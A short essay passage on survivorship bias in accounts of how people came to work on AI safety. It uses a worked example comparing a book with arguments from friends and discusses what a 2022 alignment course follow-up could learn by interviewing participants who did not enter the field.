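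All these accounts come from people who acted. They leave out everyone who read the same book or heard the same argument from a friend and did nothing, so they can make the less effective source look more effective. Suppose 600,000 people read a book and 60 of them became contributors because of it, while 400 people heard the argument from a friend and 20 became contributors as a result. A survey of contributors would find three times as many crediting the book as crediting a friend, even though the book persuaded only one reader in 10,000, compared with one in 20 of those who heard the argument from a friend.

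The follow-up of the 2022 alignment course is unusually informative because its organisers knew how many people had taken part and could compare those who went into the field with the whole group. Even so, the participants had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment. About 200 of them were not working full time on AI safety when the organisers checked. Interviewing them could show how many had tried and been turned away, how many had decided the danger was exaggerated, and how many still meant to do something about it.
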